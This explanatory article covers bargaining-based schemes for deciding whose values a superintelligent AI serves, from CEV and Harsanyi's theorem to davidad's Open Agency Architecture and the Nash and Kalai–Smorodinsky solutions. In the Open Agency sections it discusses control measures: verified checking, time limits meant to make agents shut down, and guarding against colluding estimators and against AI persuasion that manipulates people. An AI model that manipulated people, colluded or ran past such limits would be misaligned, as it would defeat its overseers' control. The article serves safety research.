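# Formal bargaining among stakeholders in designs for superintelligent AI

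## From extrapolated volition to bargaining over an AI's policy

Formal bargaining is one way to decide whose values a very capable AI system should serve when the parties behind it, which may be individuals, companies or states, want different things. Designers write down each party's preferences as numbers, and an algorithm looks for a way of running the AI that every party can accept. In the main example, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), the researcher David Dalrymple, writing as davidad, sketched a system with a "bargaining solver" that chooses among candidate plans. An influential earlier proposal for deciding whose values an AI should serve did not involve bargaining.

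### Acting on what people would want

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, gave that answer in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He started from the difference between what people ask for and what they want. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would respect his decision, while giving him box B would respect what Yudkowsky calls his volition, because Fred would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was.

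Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this to all of humanity and to much more than knowledge of the facts. A superintelligent AI would model people's minds and work out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had grown up further together. It would then act where those extrapolated wishes agree.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to consider how strong and clear people's preferences were, rather than take a majority vote. A weak and confused preference among 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one among 10%. He also thought the AI should need less consensus to prevent something than to bring it about. He expected extrapolation to resolve many conflicts, because people often disagree when one of them has a fact wrong or has not thought a problem through, but he conceded that some might remain. He wrote that the procedure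 should not force people's wishes to agree, and that if humanity turned out to want nothing coherent, the AI should stop safely and not guess.

This leaves a large middle ground of cases in which people still want incompatible things after extrapolation and doing nothing favours one side. Yudkowsky gave no exact rule for these cases. By the time he published the essay, he had decided that even his remarks on the strength of agreement might not belong in the AI's starting instructions. He also accepted as "a real possibility" that a united 80% of humanity would vote to disenfranchise the remaining 20%.

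His later account of the idea, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, covers the easy cases. If people agree that they do not want a runaway AI to kill them but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the killing and not interfere with the toppings. If two people want juice and the AI can bring only one kind, it should look for a kind they both like. If it can't find one, it should toss a coin to decide whose favourite to bring.

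Bargaining was introduced to take account of how much each side cares, which a coin toss does not. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, had imagined a parliament in which delegates of rival moral theories bargain and vote, to guide a single person unsure which theory is right. According to Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, the 2016 Arbital entry adapted the idea by having delegates represent extrapolated people. This is appealing because each delegate can concentrate its limited influence on the few decisions that matter most to the person it represents. A small group strongly opposed to animal cruelty could then block it without needing to seize control of the AI first, because hardly anyone else would gain much from the cruelty.

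Turning the image of delegates in a chamber into an algorithm requires specifying what the parties are choosing between, how much each of them values the results, and what counts as a good bargain.

### One robot, two owners

The vocabulary for this comes from economics and decision theory, and a household example can introduce it. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) mentions a couple who buy a domestic robot and give it conflicting commands. In the version used here, the couple are Ana and Ben, and the robot has one free hour on Saturday morning. It checks whether the weather is dry or wet, then either works in the garden or cleans the kitchen.

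Ana and Ben are the robot's *principals*, the people on whose behalf it acts. Dalrymple calls them "stakeholders". A *policy* is a rule that tells the robot what to do after every possible history of observations and actions. With one observation and one action left, there are only four such rules, unless the robot also randomizes.

A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number that represents how much a principal values it. Ana assigns 10 to an hour of gardening in dry weather, 4 to an hour of gardening in wet weather, and 0 to an hour in the kitchen. Ben assigns 8 to a clean kitchen, whatever the weather, and 0 to gardening. The numbers represent how each person ranks gambles, and do not measure happiness on a scale common to both. Ana's 4 means that she would be just as content with the certainty of wet-weather gardening as with a 40% chance of dry-weather gardening and a 60% chance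 of kitchen work.

A *prior* is the set of probabilities that a principal holds before the AI has observed anything. Ana and Ben both think dry and wet are equally likely. *Expected utility* is the average of a principal's utilities, weighted by the probability of each outcome. For Ana, a robot that always gardens has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7.

| Policy | Ana's expected utility | Ben's expected utility | Total, each counted at ½ |
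|---|---|---|---|
| Always garden | 7 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Always kitchen | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Garden if dry, kitchen if wet | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Kitchen if dry, garden if wet | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The policy in the bottom row is wasteful. Reversing it, so that the robot gardens in dry weather and cleans in wet, lifts Ana from 2 to 5 without making Ben worse off. A policy is *Pareto optimal* when any change that would be better for one principal would be worse for another. The other three policies in the table are Pareto optimal, even if the robot may toss coins to choose among them.

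Ana and Ben make these comparisons *ex ante*, based on what each expects before the robot acts. If Saturday turns out wet, the robot cleans the kitchen and Ana gets nothing. She may well wish then that they had chosen a different rule, but the policy is still Pareto optimal ex ante.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi found a simple description of the policies that pass this test. In the version that Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give, the principals must share one prior over the outcomes of every policy. A Pareto-optimal policy is then one that maximises the expected value of a fixed weighted sum of their utility functions:

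w1·U1 + w2·U2

Here U1 and U2 are the two utility functions. The weights w1 and w2 are nonnegative, at least one is positive, and both stay fixed whatever the AI later observes. With more principals, the sum has one term for each.

In the robot example, if the weights are scaled to add up to 1, the best policy depends on Ana's weight. If her weight is between 4/9 and 2/3, the robot should garden when it is dry and clean when it is wet. Above 2/3 it should always garden, and below 4/9 it should always clean. No choice of weights makes the wasteful policy best.

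The reason is geometric. Plot each policy as a point, with Ana's expected utility across and Ben's up. Because the robot may toss a coin between policies, the points it can reach fill a shape without dents, and at every point on the upper right edge of such a shape some straight line just touches it. The slope of that line gives the weights. The common prior matters for the next step. When Ana and Ben use the same probabilities, a weighted sum of two expectations equals the expectation of one weighted sum:

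w1·E[U1] + w2·E[U2] = E[w1·U1 + w2·U2]

So the robot can plan as if it had one owner, with one set of beliefs and one set of goals. This makes the designer's job much easier, because the whole conflict of interest reduces to choosing two numbers.

The theorem does not supply the weights, and weighing everyone equally does not settle the matter, because a weight has meaning only relative to the scale on which each principal's utilities are written. If all of Ben's utilities are doubled, his preferences stay the same, since he still ranks every gamble as he did before. With equal weights, though, the robot would now spend every Saturday in the kitchen.

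### The alternative of separate machines

Pareto optimality is also a weak requirement. A robot that always cleans the kitchen satisfies it, but Ana would be foolish to pay for half of that robot when she could buy her own.

Critch's interest in the subject comes from the case where the owners are nations. If two states cannot agree closely enough on what a shared AI should do, each may prefer to build its own. In a household, the same failure could leave two robots working against each other. Between states it could lead to an arms race, with each side hurrying to build more powerful military AI and having less time to make it safe. Nobody would then have built the shared system, so it would no longer matter whose values it should have served. Critch adds that parties are more likely to walk away from difficult or complicated negotiations, so mathematics that makes the bargaining easier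 might make cooperation more likely. That is a guess about how states behave, and the theorems do not depend on it.

Developers hold very different views about how hard alignment is, so the danger that a badly aligned superintelligence would ruin everyone won't deter all of them from racing. A developer who thinks alignment is easy will see a race worth winning, and will join a shared project only if the shared policy is attractive on its own terms. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Critch was a research fellow, took up this issue when it announced his result. MIRI's *New paper* grants that which group's values an AI is aligned with matters much less than whether it is aligned at all.

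It is less clear that the mathematics can produce such a policy. One open problem listed in the same announcement is that Critch's result does not account for what each party could get by walking away. A policy can therefore be Pareto optimal and still offer one side a deal as bad as Ana's kitchen robot.

In *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, Dalrymple (2023) comes to bargaining from a different problem, the danger that someone else deploys an unsafe superintelligence first. His remedy is a worldwide limit on computing power, enforced by monitoring. He argues for bargaining partly on moral grounds, because whoever proposes to use AI to end the period of greatest danger owes all citizens something as close as possible to a fair improvement in their situation. He also has practical reasons. Engineers and governments must be able to work together without hiding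 their goals, and he expects that nations will have to negotiate the objectives of any such project. He asks less of the AI than Yudkowsky did. It would avert catastrophe and perhaps carry out a few bounded tasks, such as supplying clean water, which would buy time for the harder problem that CEV addresses.

### Different values, different beliefs

Principals with different values must still decide how to divide the gains, even when they agree about every fact. Ana and Ben share all their probabilities but still have three Pareto-optimal policies to choose from. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid giving anyone a motive to fight over the AI's starting instructions, and he thought programmers deserved no larger vote than other people. A commenter on the Arbital entry objects that these two aims conflict. Equal weight for every living person would take influence away from almost every researcher, investor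 and regulator involved, while the natural way to prevent conflict is to give each party enough influence that it has no reason to defect. A division that prevents conflict may therefore be quite different from one that most people would call fair.

Differences of belief are a separate problem, which CEV largely avoids. Extrapolated people know what the AI knows, so most disagreements about facts should disappear before anyone compares wishes. Principals who bargain over a policy today do so with their existing beliefs. Suppose Ana is 80% sure Saturday will be dry, Ben is 80% sure it will be wet, and neither can persuade the other. Under the policy of gardening if dry and cleaning if wet, Ana expects 8 and Ben expects 6.4, each by their own probabilities. Both like the policy better than they did when they agreed about the weather, although the robot would do the same thing in the same weather.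 No single probability of rain yields both figures. A designer has to decide whether the AI should plan with one shared forecast or judge each principal's interests by that principal's own forecast. Critch and Russell proved that once beliefs differ, Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum is in general no longer compatible with Pareto optimality.

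## How the Open Agency Architecture turns stakeholders' preferences into a policy

Before the bargaining solver can compare policies, other parts of the architecture must supply a world model, a precise statement of what each stakeholder wants and a set of candidate policies. Dalrymple's short draft of December 2022 describes the whole architecture. In March 2024 he marked the draft as largely outdated and pointed readers to his later research programme, Safeguarded AI. The architecture's name and many of its broad ideas come from the open agency model of Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, in which separate AI systems, rather than a single agent, propose plans, criticise them and carry them out.

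Dalrymple wants to end the period of greatest danger without adding catastrophic risks, so he would separate three jobs: learning how the world works and what people want, planning, and acting. He cites MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a model of the game, as evidence that a system divided this way can still be very capable.

In a hypothetical example, two states share a river. The upstream state wants the AI to pump and clean water for its cities. The downstream state doesn't mind the pumps but wants the flow at the border never to fall below 100 cubic metres per second.

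### Building the world model

The chain starts with an agenda-setting system, which helps the stakeholders' representatives agree on which principles and outcomes are negotiable. In this example, the flow at the border is negotiable, but the position of the border probably isn't. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), an explanation that Dalrymple proofread, adds that the same system would decide which physical phenomenon to model next.

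AI services called modellers then use scientific data and people's ideas to produce formal models that only describe and predict. Kolly and Segerie imagine the modellers as language models close to human-level generality. For the river, the formal models would have to cover rainfall, snowmelt, evaporation and the pumps. Some modellers look for faults by generating sequences of events that the current model allows but that people would find very surprising. For example, if the model allowed the river to recover overnight from a month of drought, a hydrologist would know that the model was missing something.

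A version-control system, similar to the software that programmers use to track changes to code, stores the model and every edit to it. It also records which stakeholders have reviewed each piece, where one defers to another and where they agree to disagree. (Whether stakeholders who disagree should each plan with a model of their own is a separate question.)

Dalrymple wants a group of people to understand this world model as well as scientists understand existing science. The designers would throw away anything people could not understand in what the AI services had learned. He thinks this is feasible for world models but not for policies. The rules of Go, for example, are simple, but the best policies for playing it are far beyond human understanding.

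### Credal sets

The two states' scientists may be unable to agree on how likely a drought is in the coming year. Suppose the evidence rules out any probability below 10% or above 40%, but gives no reason to prefer one number in that range. This is Knightian uncertainty, which nobody can responsibly reduce to a single probability.

A *credal set* represents this uncertainty with a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that every mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set, and "closed" means that the set includes its boundary. In the example, the set contains every distribution that gives drought a probability from 10% to 40%. Dalrymple calls his world model "infra-Bayesian", after a theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, but explains that he mostly means credal sets. Other researchers have rediscovered these many times under other names.

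The AI can then judge a policy by its lowest expected score over the set:

worst-case value of a policy = the minimum, over all P in the credal set, of E_P[score]

Suppose pumping at full power leaves the river 50 cubic metres per second short in a drought and causes no shortage otherwise. If the score is minus the shortfall, its expected value is −5 if the probability of drought is 10% and −20 if it is 40%. The worst-case expected value is therefore −20. A planner with a single probability would have to choose a number, perhaps 25%, and would get −12.5. A planner who assumed the worst event would treat the drought as certain and get −50.

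Dalrymple's proposal needs a set of models that is neither too wide nor too narrow. A commenter on his draft describes the hope that the set will be wide enough for at least one model to expose the harm in any harmful plan, but narrow enough for a sensible plan to pass. If planners had to guard against every physically possible accident, however improbable, no plan would pass. The commenter adds that finding such a set is much of the proposal's difficulty, and that if the idea works, somebody should be able to demonstrate it in a toy problem. By the commenter's account, Dalrymple agreed.

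Kolly and Segerie also mention a practical advantage of credal sets. Modellers can include all the competing theories in a science without deciding how probable each one is. However, credal sets do not help with possibilities that nobody has thought of.

In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple also uses credal sets to discourage an AI from controlling people. He would penalise a policy for making the world diverge from the course it would take if no powerful AI acted. By itself, this penalty could reward an AI for controlling people so that they behave as predicted. He would therefore make the credal set very wide about human decisions. He argues that leaving people alone then becomes the most effective way to limit the worst-case divergence.

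### Stated requirements instead of extrapolated wishes

Elicitors are AI services that help stakeholders express what they want in the formal language of the world model. An elicitor would help the downstream state turn "don't dry up our river" into a function that scores a whole *trajectory* (a sequence of states and actions). The score is 0 if the flow never drops below 100, and minus the largest shortfall otherwise. Dalrymple's draft uses the same kind of scale for safety requirements, with 0 as the best possible value. The function scores the whole trajectory because a project that dried out the river for a month and refilled it before the deadline would pass a test of the final state alone.

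Some elicitors look for trajectories that satisfy the requirement but that people would strongly dislike, such as a river that flows at 100 cubic metres per second but is too polluted to drink. The downstream state would then add a limit on pollution. A second version-control system stores these preferences and keeps them consistent with the world model. For example, if the modellers split the river into two channels at the border, someone has to decide whether the figure of 100 cubic metres per second applies to each channel or to their combined flow.

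The elicitors never work out what the downstream state would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. Dalrymple writes in the comments that the proposal is "not to aim for coherent extrapolated volition". He is looking for a formal property that limits some of the most important bad outcomes and guarantees a minimum of good ones, such as everyone having enough resources for at least their previous standard of living. He compares this with law, which has reduced harm by defining more and more formally what is definitely bad. According to Kolly and Segerie, most of the requirements would be negative, such as not raising anyone's probability of dying. They also give Dalrymple's analogy that you can protect people's hearing without understanding music, by keeping the sound below 80 decibels.

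Dalrymple would rely mainly on dialogue to learn what people value, with the results written in a form that people can read. In designs associated with Stuart Russell, an AI instead learns this by observing what people do. Dalrymple prefers dialogue because his aims are modest. He thinks getting through the present period does not require an AI to absorb very much of human values.

Many of the negative requirements would concern boundaries. Kolly and Segerie report that Dalrymple wants to define boundaries with Markov blankets, a statistical way of marking where a system ends and its surroundings begin. Under this definition, the AI could protect people from violence or pandemics, but probably not from cancer, because cancer develops inside the boundary that the AI must respect. In a February 2023 remark collected in *Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality*, Dalrymple imagines a "night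 watchman" that would defend everyone's boundaries, including those of aggressors, and perhaps do nothing else.

Dalrymple's plan still idealises preferences somewhat. In *Threat Model*, a December 2022 post, he defines a good AI strategy as a strong Pareto improvement for a coalition of AI decision-makers large enough to carry it out, judged by what they would prefer if they were as well informed as is realistically possible. This allows for telling people more facts, but falls far short of Yudkowsky's extrapolation. Dalrymple leaves that more ambitious task for later and describes his own plan as a compromise forced by short timelines.

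### From candidate policies to deployment

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding good results. In model-based reinforcement learning, the system practises inside the world model, so its mistakes do no damage in the real world. Dalrymple would run this training with various weightings of the stakeholders' requirements to produce policies that make different trade-offs.

In the river example, suppose the upstream state gives a full supply of water a score of 10, and training yields four policies. Each worst-case figure in the table uses a 40% chance of drought, because no other probability in the credal set gives either state a lower expected score.

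| Policy | Upstream score, normal year / drought | Downstream score, normal year / drought | Worst case, upstream | Worst case, downstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump fully all year | 10 / 10 | 0 / −50 | 10 | −20 |
| Pump less in a drought | 10 / 4 | 0 / −5 | 7.6 | −2 |
| Stop pumping in a drought | 10 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Run small pumps all year | 5 / 5 | 0 / −10 | 5 | −4 |

If both scores count equally, stopping in a drought has the highest total, 6 against 5.6 for pumping less. If the upstream score counts double, pumping less wins by 13.2 to 12. Full pumping wins only when the upstream score counts more than 7.5 times as much as the downstream one. The small pumps never win, because pumping less in a drought is better for both states.

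These figures are easy to find when a year is either normal or dry, but in a realistic world model the worst case could be any of an enormous number of trajectories. A verified simulator searches for it and returns "pessimized rollouts", simulated runs in which things go as badly as the credal set permits. The training algorithm uses these runs to improve the policy. The simulator uses a method called branch and bound, which divides the possibilities into groups, calculates a limit on how bad each group can be, and discards any group that cannot contain the worst case. AI systems may guess which group to examine first. Even an untrustworthy AI could do this safely, because a bad guess wastes computing time but cannot make the final bound wrong.

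The bargaining solver calculates the utility of each surviving policy to each stakeholder and selects a Pareto-optimal bargain, which may be a lottery between policies. Dalrymple wants the random numbers for any lottery to come from a source such as drand, a public service whose output anyone can verify, so that neither state can rig the draw.

The stakeholders then receive reports on the proposed policy and on where the world is heading without it, and decide whether to deploy the policy. Dalrymple suggests a weighted majority vote, or any other procedure that a weighted majority prefers. The vote gives a minority no veto, so if the upstream state held most of the votes, it could deploy full pumping over its neighbour's protests, provided the solver had proposed it. The downstream state therefore has to rely on the earlier steps for protection, including the solver's choice of bargain.

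After approval, the top-level policy makes only high-level decisions. It might set pumping targets and leave control of the valves to narrow policies, each trained for one task and a very short period. Many separate estimators work out the state of the river from gauges and other sensors, which makes it harder for a few faulty or colluding estimators to mislead the system.

Every policy also has a time limit. In Kolly and Segerie's account, an agent's reward turns negative if it keeps running past its deadline, which gives it a reason to shut down. Their example limits are a week for the top-level policy and a minute for a narrow one. In Dalrymple's draft, the founding coalition can choose a limit of decades for the top-level policy, long enough for researchers to attempt a more ambitious kind of alignment.

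### The four hypotheses

The plan depends on four assumptions that Dalrymple names. The *Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis* holds that developers can train a world model that people fully understand and that captures the critical dynamics accurately enough to end the period of acute risk. Kolly and Segerie report that he considers this one of the largest scientific projects in history, though cheaper than the Large Hadron Collider. He thinks the model need only cover quantum chemistry and everything above it, because a policy that passed the checks would avoid risky physics experiments. But nobody can simulate even one room molecule by molecule, and Kolly and Segerie could not tell how much of the biosphere and of civilisation the model would need to include. They also knew of no infra-Bayesian simulation of any size. Kosoy had told them that only three people fully understood her infra-Bayesian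 theory, which is a problem because experts from many fields are supposed to check the model.

The *Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis*, which concerns the requirements, holds that existential safety would be very likely if a certain set of features, all understandable to people, stayed near 0, and that keeping them there is feasible. *Safety First*, a short explanation of the idea, says that avoiding disaster may be separable from getting everything we want.

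Manipulation is a difficult case. A commenter on *A list of core AI safety problems* asks how anyone could write a requirement against AI persuasion that drives people effectively insane. The commenter suggests that telling bad persuasion from good argument might require the full account of human values that Dalrymple hopes to do without. Dalrymple replies that the superintelligent planner would argue only that a policy meets the specification, and that a world model largely agnostic about human behaviour would steer the search away from propaganda. The commenter objects that any useful action has countless side effects on people, and that Dalrymple has not defined "divergence" precisely enough to permit those effects while forbidding manipulation. That gap seems serious, since the argument for leaving people alone depends on the same definition.

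The *Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis* holds that computers will be able to prove high-confidence limits on how a trained policy performs in the world model, soon enough for a sufficiently large coalition to gain by switching to the plan. Kolly and Segerie reported that the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and about a million in 2022, but that for agents trained by reinforcement learning they still worked only in simple environments. Another commenter on Dalrymple's list doubted that the approach could work even in principle, because the space of possible states is so large that a checker must simplify it, and the proof is then only as good as the simplification. Dalrymple answered that a limit proved with a simplified model can still be valid for the full one. He said that simplifying might make the limit too loose to be useful, but that nobody would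 then deploy the policy. He agreed that existing methods would not scale well, and called the framework for building world models "the hard part".

He was most confident about the *Time-Bounded Optimization Thesis*, which holds that designers can put time limits on reinforcement learning so that even very capable agents avoid locking the world into a permanent state.

Dalrymple also argues that if any of these assumptions is false, people will find out before deployment, and the project will be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is convincing for model checking, because a missing proof is easy to notice, but less so for the world model and the requirements. If the hydrologists had left an aquifer out of the river model, the proof about pumping would still succeed. Discovering the omission would depend on the services that search for surprising trajectories, and on someone recognising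 the problem.

### Objections to the plan as a whole

Nate Soares of MIRI had argued against Drexler's approach that splitting an AI into services fails because either the services lack the heart of intelligence, or one of them has enough of it to contain the whole alignment problem. In the comments on his draft, David "davidad" Dalrymple accepts that one part, the planner, would be very powerful. Formal specifications and model checking would point it at the right objective. He also accepts that he is bypassing the central problem, if that problem is building a system to which humanity would happily defer forever.

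A commenter replied that the central problem was less ambitious than that, namely to build a system that learns a great deal that people don't know, for some impressive task, without killing them. On this view, the danger might already arise among the modellers, before any planning or checking. Dalrymple thought that the modellers would mostly organise known science and that the superhuman ingenuity would go into engineering, which the checks cover. Soares, as quoted by Kolly and Segerie, doubted the plan's technical hopes but thought the plan "maybe feasible if they do work out".

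Kolly and Segerie list the bargaining itself among their criticisms of the plan. The plan uses a political bargain where other approaches try to give the AI the right goals. Someone must decide whether the stakeholders are countries, companies, religions or future generations, decide how much weight each receives, and measure what each would gain or lose. A bargaining solver cannot do this itself, because it needs the results as inputs. If the fishing villages in the river's delta had their own seat, the solver might choose a different policy.

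Dalrymple answers, much as Critch argues about arms races, that a good enough bargain gives decision-makers a reason not to race. He adds that this works only if they believe that even the winner would face a real chance of catastrophe. He also concedes that any such plan must settle who holds bargaining power, and mentions citizens' assemblies and elected representatives as candidates. *Gaia Network* (2023), a follow-up proposal, treats the political bargain as a strength, arguing that only plans that settle an AI's goals through negotiation could be feasible.

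The plan would also be difficult to carry out. Kolly and Segerie estimated that the major laboratories would have to stop building larger models for at least a year. They thought the plan needed AI systems close to general intelligence, which would leave little time to implement it, and that having so many parts that must work together raised the risk of failure. Turan, Collins and colleagues (2023), in a roadmap that Dalrymple co-wrote, concede that the requirements could slow AI development. They would welcome this if every major laboratory took part, but any that did not might choose a faster and riskier path. The roadmap therefore starts with small uses such as participatory budgeting, with written predictions from a panel of experts in place of the world model.

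Later reviewers wanted more such trials. One, who had been sceptical from the start, found it very implausible that a good enough simulation would be as easy to build as the Large Hadron Collider. This reviewer also doubted that anyone could use the approach to run a provably safe robot factory, a task the reviewer considered close to the minimum for useful AI. Most of the technical work so far had gone into mathematical foundations, and the reviewer would have preferred small prototypes to test the most doubtful assumptions.

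Reviewing *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* about two years after the proposal, one of its two authors came to a similar view. Dalrymple had done much better than expected at raising money and building coalitions, but most of the early experiments on the 2023 roadmap had not happened, and the reviewer's main concern was the lack of prototypes. One of the missing experiments was an "infra-Bayesian Super Mario", a small game world in which people could watch the method work. A reader who had studied under Kosoy asked what that could mean, and reported that Kosoy could not guess either. Another reader thought it meant running the checking system inside a video game, and later pointed out that a new call for funding under Dalrymple's programme asked for exactly that.

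## Choosing a policy with the Nash bargaining solution

Several of the candidate policies that reach the bargaining solver will usually be Pareto optimal, so the solver needs another rule to choose among them.

In the 2022 draft he signed as davidad, Dalrymple asked for "a Pareto-optimal bargaining solution" but did not say which one. In April 2023, Kolly and Segerie published a roadmap that put off the details of the bargaining mechanism until late 2024 or 2025, suggesting only that it might be "a bit like the S-process", a procedure some philanthropic funders use to combine several advisers' views on grants. Four months later, in *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple proposed to look for "a Nash bargaining solution with respect to the random dictator policy". The disagreement point is the random dictator policy, under which one principal is picked at random to choose for everyone.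 Dalrymple gave no formula and did not say whether all principals should count equally.

### Nash's problem and his four axioms

The formula comes from an economics paper, *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), which considers two people who can cooperate in more than one way, but only if both consent. Nash assumed that they were highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences, and asked how much each should expect to gain. In one example, Bill and Jack can barter but have no money. Under Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Based on the utilities Nash assigned to the items, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5.

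The solution depends on only two things: the pairs of expected utilities that the two people can reach, and the pair they get if they don't agree. Nash looked for a rule that would turn any such problem into a single outcome, and he set conditions that a reasonable rule should meet. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives them in their modern form as four axioms:

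- *Pareto optimality.* The rule always picks a Pareto-optimal outcome.
- *Symmetry.* If the problem looks the same after the two people swap places, they receive the same utility.
- *Scale invariance.* Multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change which outcome the rule picks.
- *Contraction independence*, better known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. If some options disappear but the chosen one remains, and the disagreement point stays where it was, the choice stays the same.

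Nash proved that only one rule satisfies all four. Among the outcomes that leave neither person worse off than disagreement, it picks the one with the largest value of

(uA − dA) × (uB − dB)

Here uA and uB are the two parties' expected utilities from the agreement, and dA and dB are their expected utilities from disagreement. The rule maximises the product of the two parties' gains over disagreement.

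Nash meant his solution as a prediction about rational bargainers. A bargaining solver would use it as an arbitrator does, to recommend an outcome, and Kıbrıs points out that the axioms then need a different defence. This is clearest for symmetry, which Nash used to express equal bargaining skill. A designer who builds it into a solver is deciding that the principals deserve equal treatment. The predictive reading is still useful, because principals are more likely to accept a result they would have reached on their own. Kıbrıs describes how Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky showed in 1986 that when two people take turns making offers, the outcome approaches Nash's solution as they become more patient.

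### Three policies and a lottery

Suppose training has produced three policies, X, Y and Z, for two principals, A and B. If they fail to agree, A expects a utility of 2 and B expects 1.

| Policy | A's utility | B's utility | Sum of utilities | A's gain | B's gain | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12 | 2 | 14 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Y | 7 | 6 | 13 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Z | 3 | 9 | 12 | 1 | 8 | 8 |

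A solver that added up utilities would choose X, which gives B hardly anything. The product is largest for Y.

A lottery between X and Y can do slightly better than Y alone by this measure. If the solver chooses X with probability p and Y otherwise, A's expected gain is 5 + 5p and B's is 5 − 4p. The product of these gains is 25 + 5p − 20p², which is largest when p is 1/8. The Nash solution is therefore a lottery with a 1/8 chance of X and a 7/8 chance of Y. It gives A an expected utility of 7.625 and B 5.5, and the product of their gains is about 25.3. Adding any chance of Z would lower the product.

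The product rule compares percentage changes in the principals' expected gains. Starting from Y, adding a 1% chance of X raises A's expected gain by 1% and lowers B's by only 0.8%, so the product rises. Once the chance of X reaches one in eight, a further small step would raise A's gain and lower B's by the same percentage, so the solver stops. The rule strongly protects a principal with a small gain, because losing one unit is a large percentage of that gain.

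Working in percentages also makes the scales irrelevant. Suppose B's representatives multiply all their utilities by ten, which leaves B's preferences unchanged. The policies now give B 20, 60 and 90, and disagreement gives 10. The sums become 32, 67 and 93, so a solver that adds utilities switches from X, B's least favourite policy, to Z, B's favourite. The products all increase tenfold, to 100, 250 and 80, so Y still has the largest product of the three, and the best lottery is still one-eighth X and seven-eighths Y.

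The egalitarian rule, which Kıbrıs also describes, gives both parties the same gain and makes that gain as large as possible. It would choose Y at first, with a gain of 5 each. After B's change of scale, it would choose X, where both gains are now 10. Inflating B's numbers would therefore hurt B under this rule but help B under the sum.

### Why the axioms lead to the product

Nash's proof takes less than a page, and the example can show each step. The first step is to rescale the utilities, which scale invariance allows. Each principal's gain from the disagreement point is divided by its gain in the lottery that maximises the product, which is 5.625 for A and 4.5 for B. That lottery is then at (1, 1), with X at about (1.78, 0.22), Y at about (0.89, 1.11) and Z at about (0.18, 1.78).

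The two new numbers add up to exactly 2 for X and Y, and to slightly less for Z. No feasible point can have a total above 2. If one did, mixing a small chance of it into the lottery at (1, 1) would raise the total slightly and push the product above 1. That is impossible because the lottery at (1, 1) already has the largest product.

All the feasible points fit inside a larger problem that is symmetric between A and B and has the line where the numbers total 2 as its upper edge. In that larger problem, symmetry requires equal numbers for A and B, and Pareto optimality requires a point on the upper edge, so the choice must be (1, 1). The real problem has only some of the larger problem's points but still includes (1, 1), so by contraction independence the choice is still (1, 1). Changing back to the original scales gives 7.625 and 5.5.

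Without the symmetry axiom, the other axioms allow a family of weighted rules, which raise each principal's gain to a power before multiplying. The powers represent bargaining strength. They also matter when deciding how many seats each side gets. The ordinary rule multiplies one gain per principal, so if B were two states with identical preferences and a full seat each, B's gain would count twice. The solution would then move to a lottery between Y and Z, and A's expected utility would fall from 7.625 to about 5.9, although nobody's preferences had changed.

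Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, show that weights can prevent this. They apply Nash's rule to a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The theories are the bargainers, and each theory's weight is the person's confidence in it. Splitting one theory into two identical copies doesn't change the outcome as long as the copies divide its weight between them. A solver could likewise give each of the two states half of B's weight, but somebody would still have to decide whether the states count as one party or two, because the mathematics doesn't determine that.

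### The dispute over irrelevant alternatives

Contraction independence is the most disputed of the four axioms. Nash defended it by imagining that two people agree on a fair bargain and then promise each other not to pursue certain other bargains. They lose nothing by this promise, so they should keep the original agreement.

Critics reply that options nobody chooses can still affect what a person may reasonably hope for. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt trace this objection to R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who argued in 1957 that a change in the best result open to someone might change that person's "levels of aspiration", and therefore the bargain. In the example, B can hope for 9 if Z is possible but only 6 if it isn't, and the Nash solution is the same in both cases.

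Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms also leads to a unique solution. Their rule gives each principal the same fraction of the largest gain it could get without leaving the other worse off than under disagreement, and makes that fraction as high as possible. Here the largest gains are 10 for A and 8 for B. The highest fraction that both can reach is 56.25%, which gives gains of 5.625 and 4.5. This matches the Nash solution only because of the numbers in this example.

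The difference appears when Z is removed. B's largest possible gain falls from 8 to 5, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to expected utilities of about 8.92 for A and 4.46 for B. Removing Z lowers B's expected utility by more than a point, even though Z was never going to be used.

Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced contraction independence with an axiom of monotonicity. Under this axiom, adding options should not make one principal worse off if the best the other could hope for stays the same. Kıbrıs notes that Nash's rule violates this. If only X and Z were available, the Nash solution would be a lottery giving A an expected utility of about 7.64 and B about 5.39. Adding Y, a good compromise, doesn't change the best either principal could hope for, but it lowers A's expected utility slightly, to 7.625. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, both principals gain from the addition.

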